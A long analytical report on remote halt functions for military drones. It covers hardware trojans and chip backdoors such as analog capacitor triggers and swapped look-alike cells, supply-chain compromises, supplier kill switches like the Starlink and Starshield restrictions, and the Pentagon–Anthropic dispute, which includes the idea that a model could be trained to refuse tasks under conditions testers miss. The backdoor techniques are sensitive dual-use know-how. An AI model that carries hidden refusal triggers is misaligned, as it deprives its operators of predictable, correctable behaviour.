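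If a government orders its drones home on the evening of a ceasefire while false navigation signals cover the area, some will fly to the wrong place. A genuine halt order should therefore make each drone disarm its warhead first, because it can do that without knowing where it is.

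## Checking chips, software and suppliers for hidden off switches

Every defence described so far depends on the drone's chips and software working as designed. If an enemy has altered the receiver, the drone may halt on an unauthenticated signal or ignore a genuine, correctly signed order. The owner has to find such changes before the fighting starts, even though many companies have handled the parts.

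### Trigger and effect

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger and an effect. The trigger waits for a condition, such as a date, a rare sequence of instructions or a particular number in a message. The effect is what the circuit does when that condition is met. Puschner, Moos and colleagues give a kill switch as one example of an effect in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. In a halt mechanism, the most damaging effects would be accepting any order, which allows a false halt, and rejecting every order, which causes a missed one.

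Testers usually check a chip by feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. The chip behaves perfectly until the trigger fires, so they have to hit on the trigger by luck. Suppose, as an illustration, that it is one particular 64-bit number and that testers can try a billion numbers a second for a whole year:

(10⁹ × 31,536,000) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0017

Testers who tried a billion inputs a second for a year would have a 0.17% chance of finding a hidden off switch triggered by a single 64-bit value. An enemy guessing the 64-bit tag on a halt order at the same rate would face the same odds, so an owner who trusts the tag has to accept that an enemy can hide a trigger equally well.

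A trigger can also be a counter. At 100 million steps a second, a 50-bit counter takes 130 days to fill, far longer than a factory test. This trigger would work in a radar or a command-post computer that stays on for months, but a drone that loses power after every flight would usually reset the counter. An enemy who wants to stop drones at a chosen moment needs a trigger that arrives from outside, for example in a radio message, a navigation signal or a software update.

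### Where a change can enter

| Stage | A possible way in | Why the owner may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An insider, altered design software, or a circuit block from another company | The finished chip matches its design files |
| Handover to the factory | Someone intercepts the files or breaks into the factory's upload site | The designers' own copy is still clean |
| Manufacture | A factory employee edits the files | Production runs normally |
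| Transport and assembly | Someone swaps genuine parts for altered ones | The parts that the owner samples may all be genuine |
| Updates | Someone breaks into the supplier's server | Customers expect files from that server |
| Repair | A technician's laptop or a spare part carries the change | Acceptance tests are long over |

Most companies that design chips have them made in another company's factory, so research has concentrated on the handover of designs and on manufacture. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person at the factory with access to the design files could make a change without help from anyone else there.

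Intruders may also pose as suppliers. 24 Канал reports that since February 2026 a hacking group called GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones to get into the networks of Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies.

### An undocumented way into a military-grade chip

The best-known finding in a real product comes from Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012). They studied the ProASIC3, a chip sold for military and other uses, whose circuit customers configure after buying it. Through the chip's test port they found undocumented commands protected by a secret key, which they extracted by analysing the chip's electrical emissions while it ran. With the key, they wrote, an attacker could read out the customer's design, change the chip's other keys or permanently damage it. The function was built into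 the silicon, so no update could remove it.

The maker, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but that this was disabled in shipped chips and nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode. It also complained that the researchers had not given it enough detail to confirm or refute their claims. The paper contains no evidence that China was responsible, although early press reports blamed it.

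The two accounts conflict over whether a customer's passcode protected the function, but they agree that engineers included the function on purpose. A drone's owner should therefore ask suppliers about test functions as well as looking for sabotage, because a stolen key would open a legitimate test port as easily as a malicious one. In this case the danger to a drone in flight was small, because an attacker normally has to connect to the test port, but it would have been greater during repair.

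### A trigger that stores charge

Four years later, Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed how small a trojan can be. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), they took the position of a dishonest factory employee who receives a finished design and adds a component about the size of one logic gate. It works like a leaky bucket:

1. A tiny capacitor sits beside a wire that seldom changes value in normal use.
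2. Each time the wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then leaks away.
3. If a program makes the wire switch many times in quick succession, the charge builds up faster than it leaks.
4. When the charge passes a threshold, the circuit forces one stored bit in the processor to a value that the attacker chose, such as the bit that gives a program full control.

Suppose each switch adds a tenth of the charge needed and the charge leaks away in a microsecond. Ten switches within a fiftieth of a microsecond would fire the trojan, but ten thousand spread evenly over a second would leave the capacitor almost empty. The attacker can therefore choose a pattern that no ordinary program produces. Yang's team manufactured a processor containing the trojan, which worked when they triggered it and stayed dormant while they ran a range of standard test programs.

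Many tools for checking chips treat every wire as either 0 or 1, so they can miss a backdoor triggered by a slowly charging capacitor. However, to trigger it, the attacker must be able to run a chosen program on the processor. An outsider has much less opportunity to do that on a drone that accepts only a few fixed commands than on a general-purpose computer.

### Comparing a chip with its design

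If testers cannot make the trigger fire, they can look for the circuit itself. They grind or etch the chip down layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that testers then compare the pictures with those of a "golden chip", one known to be clean, and that the process destroys the inspected chip. Another method measures signals that the chip gives off and leaves it intact, but it also requires a golden chip. If the factory changed every chip in the batch, testers have no golden chip to use.

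Puschner and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2023 by comparing the pictures with the design files. They had four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Because they could not alter finished chips, one team member secretly made 40 changes to the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch, and the others had to find them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits. Their software also flagged 500 untouched cells (small standard blocks that each carry out one logical operation) among more than 1.5 million. If checking a flagged cell by eye takes five minutes, an analyst could clear all 500 in about 42 hours.

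In 2026, Dorschel's team found the three missed changes using the same images, so a better microscope was not needed. The images show the tiny vertical connections in each cell as bright dots. For each type of cell, the researchers combined 50 examples to remove dirt and noise, then measured how well the dots of different types matched. If 12 of 16 dots matched, for example, the similarity was 0.75. With this method they found all the original changes at all four sizes, and had fewer false alarms at three of them.

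They also found that some pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of dots, so cleaner pictures of this kind would not tell them apart. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. In most of these pairs, the cells had opposite functions. For example, one passes its input on unchanged and the other flips it.

Dorschel and colleagues then used look-alike cells to put a backdoor into the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. They swapped three cells in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version, without changing the wiring. The swaps made the check on whether a program has permission for an operation always pass. The researchers did not manufacture the chips, and they based their conclusion that an inspector would see nothing wrong on existing pictures of the same cells.

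This backdoor is easier to catch than its size suggests because it has no trigger, so anyone who tries a forbidden operation in testing will see it succeed. Hiding the effect behind a trigger would require many more swapped cells, giving inspectors more to find. Microscopes that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might also distinguish some of the look-alikes, though examining a whole chip this way would be expensive. During design, engineers can list the look-alike pairs in a cell library and avoid using them, which the researchers expect would add very little chip area and barely reduce speed.

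Careful layout offers only limited protection, however. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to make layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process resistant to trojans, while three attackers looked for ways in. Even the best layouts had some weakness the attackers could exploit. A designer of halt receivers may therefore be better off with an older, larger and simpler chip. Checking a 128-bit secret needs little computing power, and a small circuit leaves inspectors fewer cells to examine.

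### What the field cases establish

These laboratory results show that hidden off switches are feasible. Evidence that anyone has used one in war is much weaker.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. Sally Adee reported in IEEE Spectrum the following year that some observers suspected someone had used a coded signal to activate a hidden backdoor in the radar's commercial microprocessors. This was speculation, but it has been repeated so often that a reader could mistake the case for an established precedent. Aviation Week described other possible explanations, including jamming, bombs on a radar site and an intrusion into the air-defence network. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 without explaining how its aircraft got through, and nobody has published an examination of the radar's chips.

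The pager attack in Lebanon is far better documented. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had issued to its members exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put some through airport-style scanners and found nothing.

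The attack shows that a state can enter a wary buyer's supply chain and stay undetected for months. It is weak evidence about trojans in chips, because the attackers controlled the product and could build it as they liked, so they didn't need to slip a tiny change past an honest manufacturer. Comparing the product with its design files under a microscope would not help such a buyer, since the seller also supplies the files.

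In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, Europeans began to ask whether Washington could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. A spokesman for the German electronics company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that no such switch existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has produced evidence of a switch in the F-35.

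The documented issue is that F-35 operators depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. An air force cut off from these could still fly the next morning, but over the following months its aircraft would become less effective and fewer would be fit to fly. Searching the aircraft for a hidden circuit would not prevent this, because the supplier would be withholding a service, possibly lawfully.

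### How one file grounded Germany's drones

The most useful recent case for a drone force concerns Quantum Systems, a Bavarian company that makes the Vector, a small reconnaissance drone. The German armed forces call the drone the Falke, and operators plan and control its flights with ground software called QBase. Antipov's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on the company, Der Spiegel, the Financial Times and Reuters.

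- In late October 2026 the company discovered that attackers had broken into its network and placed a malicious file on the server that distributes QBase updates. The file had reached servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers.
- The German armed forces stopped flying the company's drones until they knew more. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026), relaying Der Spiegel, reports that they grounded the whole fleet that month. The company also had to miss a recent military exercise, according to the Financial Times.
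- On 12 November the attack became public. The company blamed "hostile actors", and said that it had contained the threat and that its drones were safe to use.
- By 13 November the German drones were flying again, the company told Reuters.

Nobody has confirmed that the malware reached any aircraft, and the number of customers who installed the file is unknown. The company has not explained how the attackers got in or what the malware could do. Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence service and cybersecurity agency are investigating, and so is a public prosecutor, as *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* reports. They have not named the attackers. B.T.'s *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026) reports that the defence ministry would not discuss the readiness of its equipment. The length of the grounding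 is therefore uncertain, but the dates suggest about two weeks.

The people entitled to stop the fleet decided to stop it, and had good reason to, so this was not a false halt in the strict sense. Suppose, for illustration, there was a 5% chance that the malware could sabotage the drones, and sabotage would carry a loss of 100. Flying on then had an expected loss of 5. If grounding reconnaissance drones for two weeks in peacetime carried a loss of 2, grounding was the better choice. During an offensive, the same two weeks might carry a loss of 40, and the commander should keep flying unless the chance of sabotage is above 40%.

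The company's customers seem to have divided along these lines. The company said the German armed forces were the only customer to stop flying its drones, which Ukraine's forces also use. Xinhua noted that the Ukrainian military had not commented, so whether it weighed the risk or couldn't spare the drones is unknown.

Suspicion alone can halt a fleet, so an intruder who wants only that does not need a working off switch and may even want the owner to find a suspect file. The owner can limit the damage by recording which ground stations installed which software version and keeping an offline copy of the last version it trusts. It can then shut down the stations that installed the suspect file and restore the rest without waiting for investigators to clear everything.

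### What each defence costs

Trusted factories protect against tampering during manufacture, but they will still build any trojan that is already in the design. The Pentagon has used accredited chip factories, with vetted staff and guarded files, since 2004. These factories offer a narrower choice of technology and charge more for small production runs. GlobalFoundries, for years the programme's main source of chips, stopped developing the most advanced generation in 2018. That matters less for a halt receiver than for an onboard AI system, which needs a fast modern chip.

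Inspection works best when the enemy has changed every chip, because the owner then needs to destroy only one to find the change. It works badly against altered parts that somebody has mixed in with genuine ones. If 5% of the chips in a delivery are altered, inspecting ten gives only a 40% chance of picking a bad one, even if the inspectors recognise every trojan they see:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Raising the chance to 95% requires testing 59 chips, and each one takes days of laboratory work. Sealed packaging and a record of who has held the parts are cheaper ways to protect against swaps.

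Signed updates are the obvious answer to an attack like the one on Quantum Systems, and they add only modest work. Somebody has to guard a signing key, and every receiving computer has to check signatures. The key should be on a separate machine with no connection to the update server, so that an intruder on the server can replace a file but cannot sign the replacement. Reports of the October attack differ on a detail that determines whether this would have stopped it. Xinhua, citing the Financial Times, describes a malicious file disguised as an update, which a signature check should reject. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*, citing Der Spiegel, says the attackers put malware into an update prepared for QBase. If they did so before the company signed it, the signature would have been valid. That happened to the American software company SolarWinds in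 2020, when up to 18,000 customers received a properly signed update containing a backdoor.

A second team can reduce this risk by building the update independently from the same source code and comparing the two builds. The owner can also install each update on a tenth of the force and wait before installing it on the rest. Both measures delay repairs to known flaws, and a hidden trigger can stay dormant until after the waiting period.

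Mixed suppliers limit what any single trojan can do. As Vignard warned, varied equipment is harder to operate together, and the owner also has to pay for several sets of tests, spares and training. The benefit depends on how many drones the mission needs. Suppose that each supplier has a 2% chance of containing an off switch that an enemy can use, and that an attack by 250 drones succeeds if at least 150 keep flying. These figures are illustrative:

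| | One supplier | Three suppliers, a third of the force each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the enemy can stop some drones | 2% | 5.9% |
| Chance that the attack fails | 2% | 0.12% |
| Average number of drones lost | 5 | 5 |

Buying from three suppliers nearly triples the chance of an incident but makes a failed attack about 17 times less likely, because losing one supplier's drones still leaves about 167. The average loss stays the same. The calculation assumes that the suppliers share nothing important, but three drone makers may well buy the same radio chip. An owner therefore needs a list of the components inside each drone, including those the suppliers bought from other companies. If one component comes under suspicion, the commander can also use the list to see which drones can keep flying.

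### Why a halt function is a ready-made target

To stop a drone that has no halt function, an attacker needs a trojan that can receive a signal, recognise it and act on something vital, such as the motors. A drone with a remote halt already has a receiver that stays on throughout the flight and a tested path from that receiver to the motors or warhead, so the trojan only has to bypass the check on the halt order.

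However long the secret, the receiver's check of a halt order usually ends in a single bit that means "genuine" or "not genuine". The Ibex backdoor attacked this kind of decision by swapping two or three cells. A similar change in a halt receiver could make the drone accept any order, or none, while the cryptography looked as strong as before. After a false halt, the drone's log might record the order as valid, which would lead investigators to look for a stolen key.

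Designers can make tampering harder to hide by having the receiver require a long pattern of bits at the final step instead of a single bit, so that swapping a couple of cells is not enough. Testers should also send many wrong orders, which will immediately expose a check that accepts every order, but not one with a hidden trigger.

A stronger measure is to have two chips from different makers check each order separately, and to halt the drone only if both approve. An enemy could then force a false halt only by compromising both chips. If each has a 2% chance of carrying a trojan, the chance that both do is 0.04%. But a trojan in either chip could block a genuine order, and the chance of that is about 4%. Letting the drone halt when either chip approves reverses the two figures, as it does with two radio channels.

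Leaving out the halt function removes less risk than it seems to, because nearly every drone already has commands to land, return home or cut its motors, and a trojan could use those instead. Including the function mainly adds two targets, the halt receiver and its check on incoming orders. Both are small enough for the owner to build on a separate, simple chip and inspect more thoroughly than anything else on board.

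## Accounting for companies that can switch off a force

If a drone force uses a product that works only while the company behind it provides a service, that company can stop the force from its own offices. Inspecting the chips won't reveal this power, and authentication doesn't protect against it, because nobody has to forge an order.

### How a supplier comes to hold the switch

Each terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is linked to an account, and the network needs the terminal's location to serve it. SpaceX can therefore tell whose terminal it is, where it is and how fast it is moving, and can set rules for service based on any of the three. Suppliers of other equipment have similar controls.

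| Lever | What the company can do | When the force notices |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspend a customer or a list of devices | Immediately |
| Coverage map | Refuse service inside an area | When a weapon crosses the line |
| Speed limit | Drop any terminal that moves too fast | When a weapon accelerates |
| Activation | Refuse to approve a new device | Before its first flight |
| Updates | Withhold them, or remove a function | Weeks or months later |
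| Terms of service | Claim a right to use the other levers | When the company enforces them |

A company may have the right to withdraw its service, but that doesn't give it the right to decide whether its customer's army attacks. If the withdrawal stops the army's drones, their owner has suffered a false halt.

### Starlink in 2022 and 2023

According to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026), the first Starlink terminals arrived in Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days into Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian units relied on them within months, and several units lost service that autumn.

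In September 2022, Ukrainian boats carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates Starlink, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. The difference matters to a planner because sending a terminal ahead can reveal a permanent gap in coverage, but not a cut-off that the company has yet to order.

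Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink service cut in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost their connection and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In October 2022, about 1,300 terminals stopped working because of a payment dispute, and the effect on the units using them was the same as jamming. CNN reported that SpaceX was charging $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in total.

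In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones. For military work SpaceX offers Starshield, a more secure service on the same satellites, which it sells under government contracts, mainly to the Pentagon. Kuragina reports that a Pentagon contract disclosed in December 2024 connected another 2,500 of Ukraine's terminals to Starshield, bringing the total to 3,000. Ukraine had about 160,000 Starlink terminals by early 2025, so its long-range drones came to depend on the small and easily identified group connected to Starshield.

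### The whitelist of February 2026

Russian forces used Starlink too, with terminals bought through intermediaries, although SpaceX doesn't sell it in Russia. Meduza (2026) reports that Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, began using video-guided drones in late 2025 against moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway, the main Ukrainian supply route in the western Donbas. SpaceX responded in early 2026 with its first speed limits, which didn't apply to Ukrainian terminals with access to Starshield's protocols.

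In February, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a whitelist of approved terminals. Ukrainian owners registered theirs, and SpaceX disconnected terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list. This was difficult because only about half of Ukraine's terminals had come through official channels, and the state had no complete record of the rest. For example, if the army had 100,000 terminals and the owners of 3% missed the deadline, SpaceX would disconnect 3,000 of the army's own terminals.

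Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers described serious disruption to Russian communications. AFP calculated from Institute for the Study of War maps that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest advance since the summer of 2023. The institute thought the Ukrainian attacks had probably taken advantage of the cut-off.

Factors other than the cut-off may also explain Ukraine's gains. At about the same time, the Russian authorities began slowing down Telegram, an app that Russian units used to coordinate. Russia had also held some of the recaptured ground thinly, with small groups that commanders had sent far forward. The gains were concentrated east of the city of Zaporizhzhia, although the whitelist applied along the whole front. Russia's loss of Starlink therefore probably helped an attack that Ukraine was already able to make, but it did not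 by itself cause the Russian line to give way.

Ukrainian hackers exploited the confusion by offering Russian soldiers a fake service for registering their terminals. The group, which calls itself the 256th Cyber Assault Division, said it had collected 2,420 sets of data on terminals and their locations, along with $5,870 in fees. Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were also trying to get onto the genuine list by pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals for them.

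A force that suddenly loses a service is an easy target for anyone who promises to restore it. Units should learn in advance which office handles registration. If service is lost, they should contact that office through a number or line they already have, as they would to confirm a halt order.

### The speed cap on Ukraine's drones

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their links when they flew above a certain speed. Accounts of that speed differ. Meduza put it at 160 km/h on the first morning and 60–80 km/h the next day, before it rose again. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Reuters on 15 October that terminals were working at up to 160 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Zelensky later said the limit ranged from 130 to 161 km/h in different parts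 of the front.

Kuragina reports that Oko Gora, an open-source project that counts hits on Russian equipment, recorded 71% fewer hits on the first day than its daily average for the previous month. One commander told journalists that his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. The 71% drop measures the initial shock. It covers a single day and includes only recorded hits, and some units may have grounded their drones until they understood the problem.

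A speed cap can nevertheless do great damage while the link still works. Suppose, as an illustration, that a drone has to pass five groups of Russian gunners and survives each with probability 0.8. At half the speed it spends twice as long within range of each group, so its chance of surviving each falls to 0.8², or 0.64:

- At full speed, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the drones arrive.
- At half speed, 0.64⁵ ≈ 11% arrive.

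Arrivals fall by two-thirds, although the operators never lose contact.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) announced on 24 October that its monitoring showed stable connections above 400 km/h. Zelensky also said the service had been restored, but Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, cites his adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that the cap remained. On 12 November Zelensky said that the restrictions had returned (Euronews, 2026, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*), and they were still in force on 25 November. Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, wrote on 2 December that the cap still prevented interceptor drones from catching Russia's jet-powered Shaheds.

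The second cap applies only over Ukrainian land that Russia occupies, according to a senior Ukrainian officer cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). It has affected drones such as the Fire Point FP-2, which carries up to 200 kg as far as 700 km. Another military source said that some missions had suffered extremely high losses and that commanders had cancelled others.

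Air defence also suffered. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that interceptors were losing contact with their operators above 100 miles per hour in a month when Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones, 12 times as many as in August. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, thought October's changes had affected military operations only briefly and hurt civilians more.

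The cap also creates a risk of missed halts, because an operator cannot recall a drone that is flying too fast to keep its link. A designer can reduce this risk by having the drone slow down for a minute whenever it loses the satellite connection. But a slower drone is easier to shoot down, so the owner might enable this behavior only during a ceasefire.

### A halt that nobody admits ordering

Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, but they did not identify who made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Washington gave Kyiv the same explanation when Kyiv called. The reports came while President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian refineries, blaming the attacks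 for high fuel prices before the midterm elections.

A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, which did not rule out that someone else had. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) notes that the White House separately called the disruption a "technical malfunction". Trump denied making any decision about Starlink for Ukraine.

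Musk said on 15 October that the American government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then denied that anyone in the White House had ordered a slowdown and said Ukraine did not have access to Starshield at all (UNN, *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield — Rubio*, 2026). On 20 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also denied giving such an order and said the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service (h.ua, *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті*, 2026; Carter, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*, 2026).

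The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown of the military service. Rubio said on 21 October that access was a matter for SpaceX and Musk, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Starlink Access in Ukraine a Decision For Musk, Not White House* (2026).

On 24 October Musk offered another explanation. He said that Ukraine had broken the rules of the civilian service, Starlink, by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials disputed the accusation. Musk described the permitted use as "civilian or defensive", but the published terms that Silverman quotes describe Starlink as "not designed or intended" for either offensive or defensive weaponry. Under that wording, an interceptor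 drone protecting a power station is no more acceptable than a drone attacking a depot, and a customer could not have learned from the terms which one SpaceX would tolerate.

When the cap returned in November, SpaceX denied imposing any restrictions and told Kyiv there was a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe it.

Some of these statements are compatible. SpaceX may have restricted Starlink under its own terms while somebody else limited Starshield. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal could also both be right, if someone in the White House made the request and Musk had his engineers carry it out. A pure malfunction is the least convincing explanation. If the Ukrainian officer is right that the cap stops at the edge of occupied territory, somebody probably drew that line on a coverage map, which is evidence of a decision but does not identify who made it. NATO could not tell either.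 NV's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026) reports that a senior NATO official called the situation "ambiguous and confusing" on 1 December.

The uncertainty makes the halt harder to deal with. Ukraine did not know whom to persuade, so it appealed to everyone, and in October Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and the president. Commanders could not find out how long the cap would last or where it applied, and one drone brigade had to keep testing how fast it could fly. A force in this position may also mistake an enemy's intrusion into the network for another political decision, and lose days on diplomacy before its engineers look for the intruder.

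Investigations are too slow to help during a battle. The Republican senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on two House appropriations panels, wrote to Hegseth on 19 October asking who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. They gave him thirty days to report, three times as long as the first cap lasted.

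### DJI and drones that work offline

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small civilian drones, has less control over its customers. A buyer activates a new drone through DJI's app, and the drone can then fly without contacting the company.

DJI's drones have long carried software with a map of no-fly zones around airports and other sensitive places. In 2017 the company extended these zones over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones. The restrictions work only on drones that have received the updated map and whose users haven't altered the software.

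In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using in Ukraine. DJI answered that it could create a no-fly zone over the country if Ukraine formally asked, but that the zone would apply to every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's own. It would also miss drones that stayed offline. SpaceX could treat the two armies differently in 2026 because it had a list of Ukrainian terminals and a live connection to every device, neither of which DJI had.

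DJI's tracking system caused a second dispute. The company's drones broadcast their own position and their pilot's, and DJI sold police forces and airports a receiver, AeroScope, that could pick up these signals from many kilometres away. In Ukraine, this safety feature exposed DJI's customers to enemy fire. Ukrainian officials accused the company of letting Russia use AeroScope to find Ukrainian pilots while Ukraine's own receivers malfunctioned. DJI denied disabling anything.

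On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. Both armies kept flying its drones, which they bought through resellers in other countries. Many units also installed modified software that removed the no-fly zones and the position broadcasts. This freed them from DJI but made them dependent on whoever wrote the modification. In 2025, hackers broke into servers that distributed a version popular with Russian units.

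A supplier can also remove a halt function that other people rely on. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with warnings that pilots can dismiss. An airport that had counted on the zones lost that protection through an ordinary update.

### AI models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI model can resemble either Starlink or a DJI drone, depending on where it runs. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can close the customer's account at any moment. If it runs on the customer's computers, the developer may have no connection to it. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued in court in 2026 about how much power the developer keeps in the second case.

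Anthropic's model Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks when the company and the Pentagon fell out over the model's terms of use. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a status that keeps a supplier out of sensitive contracts. Anthropic sued in March.

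The government argued that elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than a contractor, must decide how to use a lawful weapon. Its lawyers said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during military operations if the company believed someone was crossing its limits. A customer that discovered such a change in the middle of an operation would learn of it too late to plan around it. The lawyers also pointed out that AI models are easy to manipulate.

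Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch once the Pentagon had deployed the model. Its staff could not log in to the classified systems, and it could not install an update without approval from the government and its cloud provider. The company also argued that it had negotiated openly over two limits and that the government was punishing it for disagreeing.

Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different moments. A company without access to a deployed model cannot switch it off in the middle of a battle. But it can train the model beforehand to refuse certain tasks, and testers may not find every condition that sets off the refusal. This is like a trigger hidden in a chip, except that the developer may have announced it publicly. The company can also decline to supply the next version, much as a manufacturer can withhold spare parts.

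Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, doubted that stubbornness over contract terms was enough to make a supplier a potential saboteur. She noted that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the government's measures. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another procurement law, while that case continued. The judges gave more weight to the government's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. They also asked both sides to explain whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivering them, and scheduled arguments for May.

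Those orders were provisional, so a contractor should check for later rulings before relying on either. A designer can ask any supplier the appeals judges' question without waiting for the courts. The answer should cover who can log in, who approves updates, what the model will refuse to do, and how long the current version would stay useful if no new version followed.

### The case for letting suppliers keep some control

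The whitelist of February 2026 is the best argument for supplier control. Russian units physically held their terminals, so Ukraine could not have disconnected them by changing its own equipment. SpaceX could disconnect them in days without using force. An owner that insists on equipment nobody can switch off remotely must accept that nobody can switch it off after an enemy steals it.

A supplier may also restrain a customer. Musk said he refused coverage near Crimea because it risked a wider war, and a company that sees its product used in a massacre has good reason to withdraw it. But a company sees little of what happens on the battlefield, does not answer to voters for the result, and may do business with the other side or with a government that does. It could also misjudge the risk of escalation, and its mistake would harm the customer's soldiers.

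These arguments support different amounts of control. To stop thieves, the supplier only needs to be able to cut off terminals that the owner has reported stolen or never registered. To restrain the owner, it must be able to cut off terminals that the owner still wants to use. A buyer can readily grant the first power and should try to limit the second. Managing the whitelist is not enough by itself to limit the second power, because the October cap restricted Ukrainian terminals that Kyiv had approved for use.

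### Contracts, ownership, second suppliers and local copies

The cheapest remedy is a contract. It can require the supplier to give notice before limiting a service, except for stolen equipment, and to issue any restriction as a signed message stating who authorised it, the area it covers, the reason and when it expires, much like a properly authenticated halt order. Ukraine received neither advance notice nor such a message in October.

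The notice has to be long enough for the force to convert its equipment. If a force had 3,000 drones on one satellite service and could fit another radio to 60 a day, converting them all would take 50 days, and a week's notice would be enough for only 420. A government may also order the supplier to break the contract, and a customer that depends on somebody else's contract may have no rights under it. Starshield's main customer is the Pentagon, so Ukraine might not be able to enforce the terms even if they were in its favour.

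A company loses its veto over a system if the state both owns and runs it, and the White House's June memorandum rules out such a veto for American military AI. Formal ownership alone may not be enough. Musk describes Starshield as government property, but it uses Starlink's satellites as its backbone, and Hegseth treated the provider as free to impose limits. If an ally relied on a system that Washington fully controlled, a foreign government could switch it off instead of a company. Kuragina estimates that an independent satellite network would take years to build, and the European Union does not expect full service from its planned network, IRIS², before about 2030.

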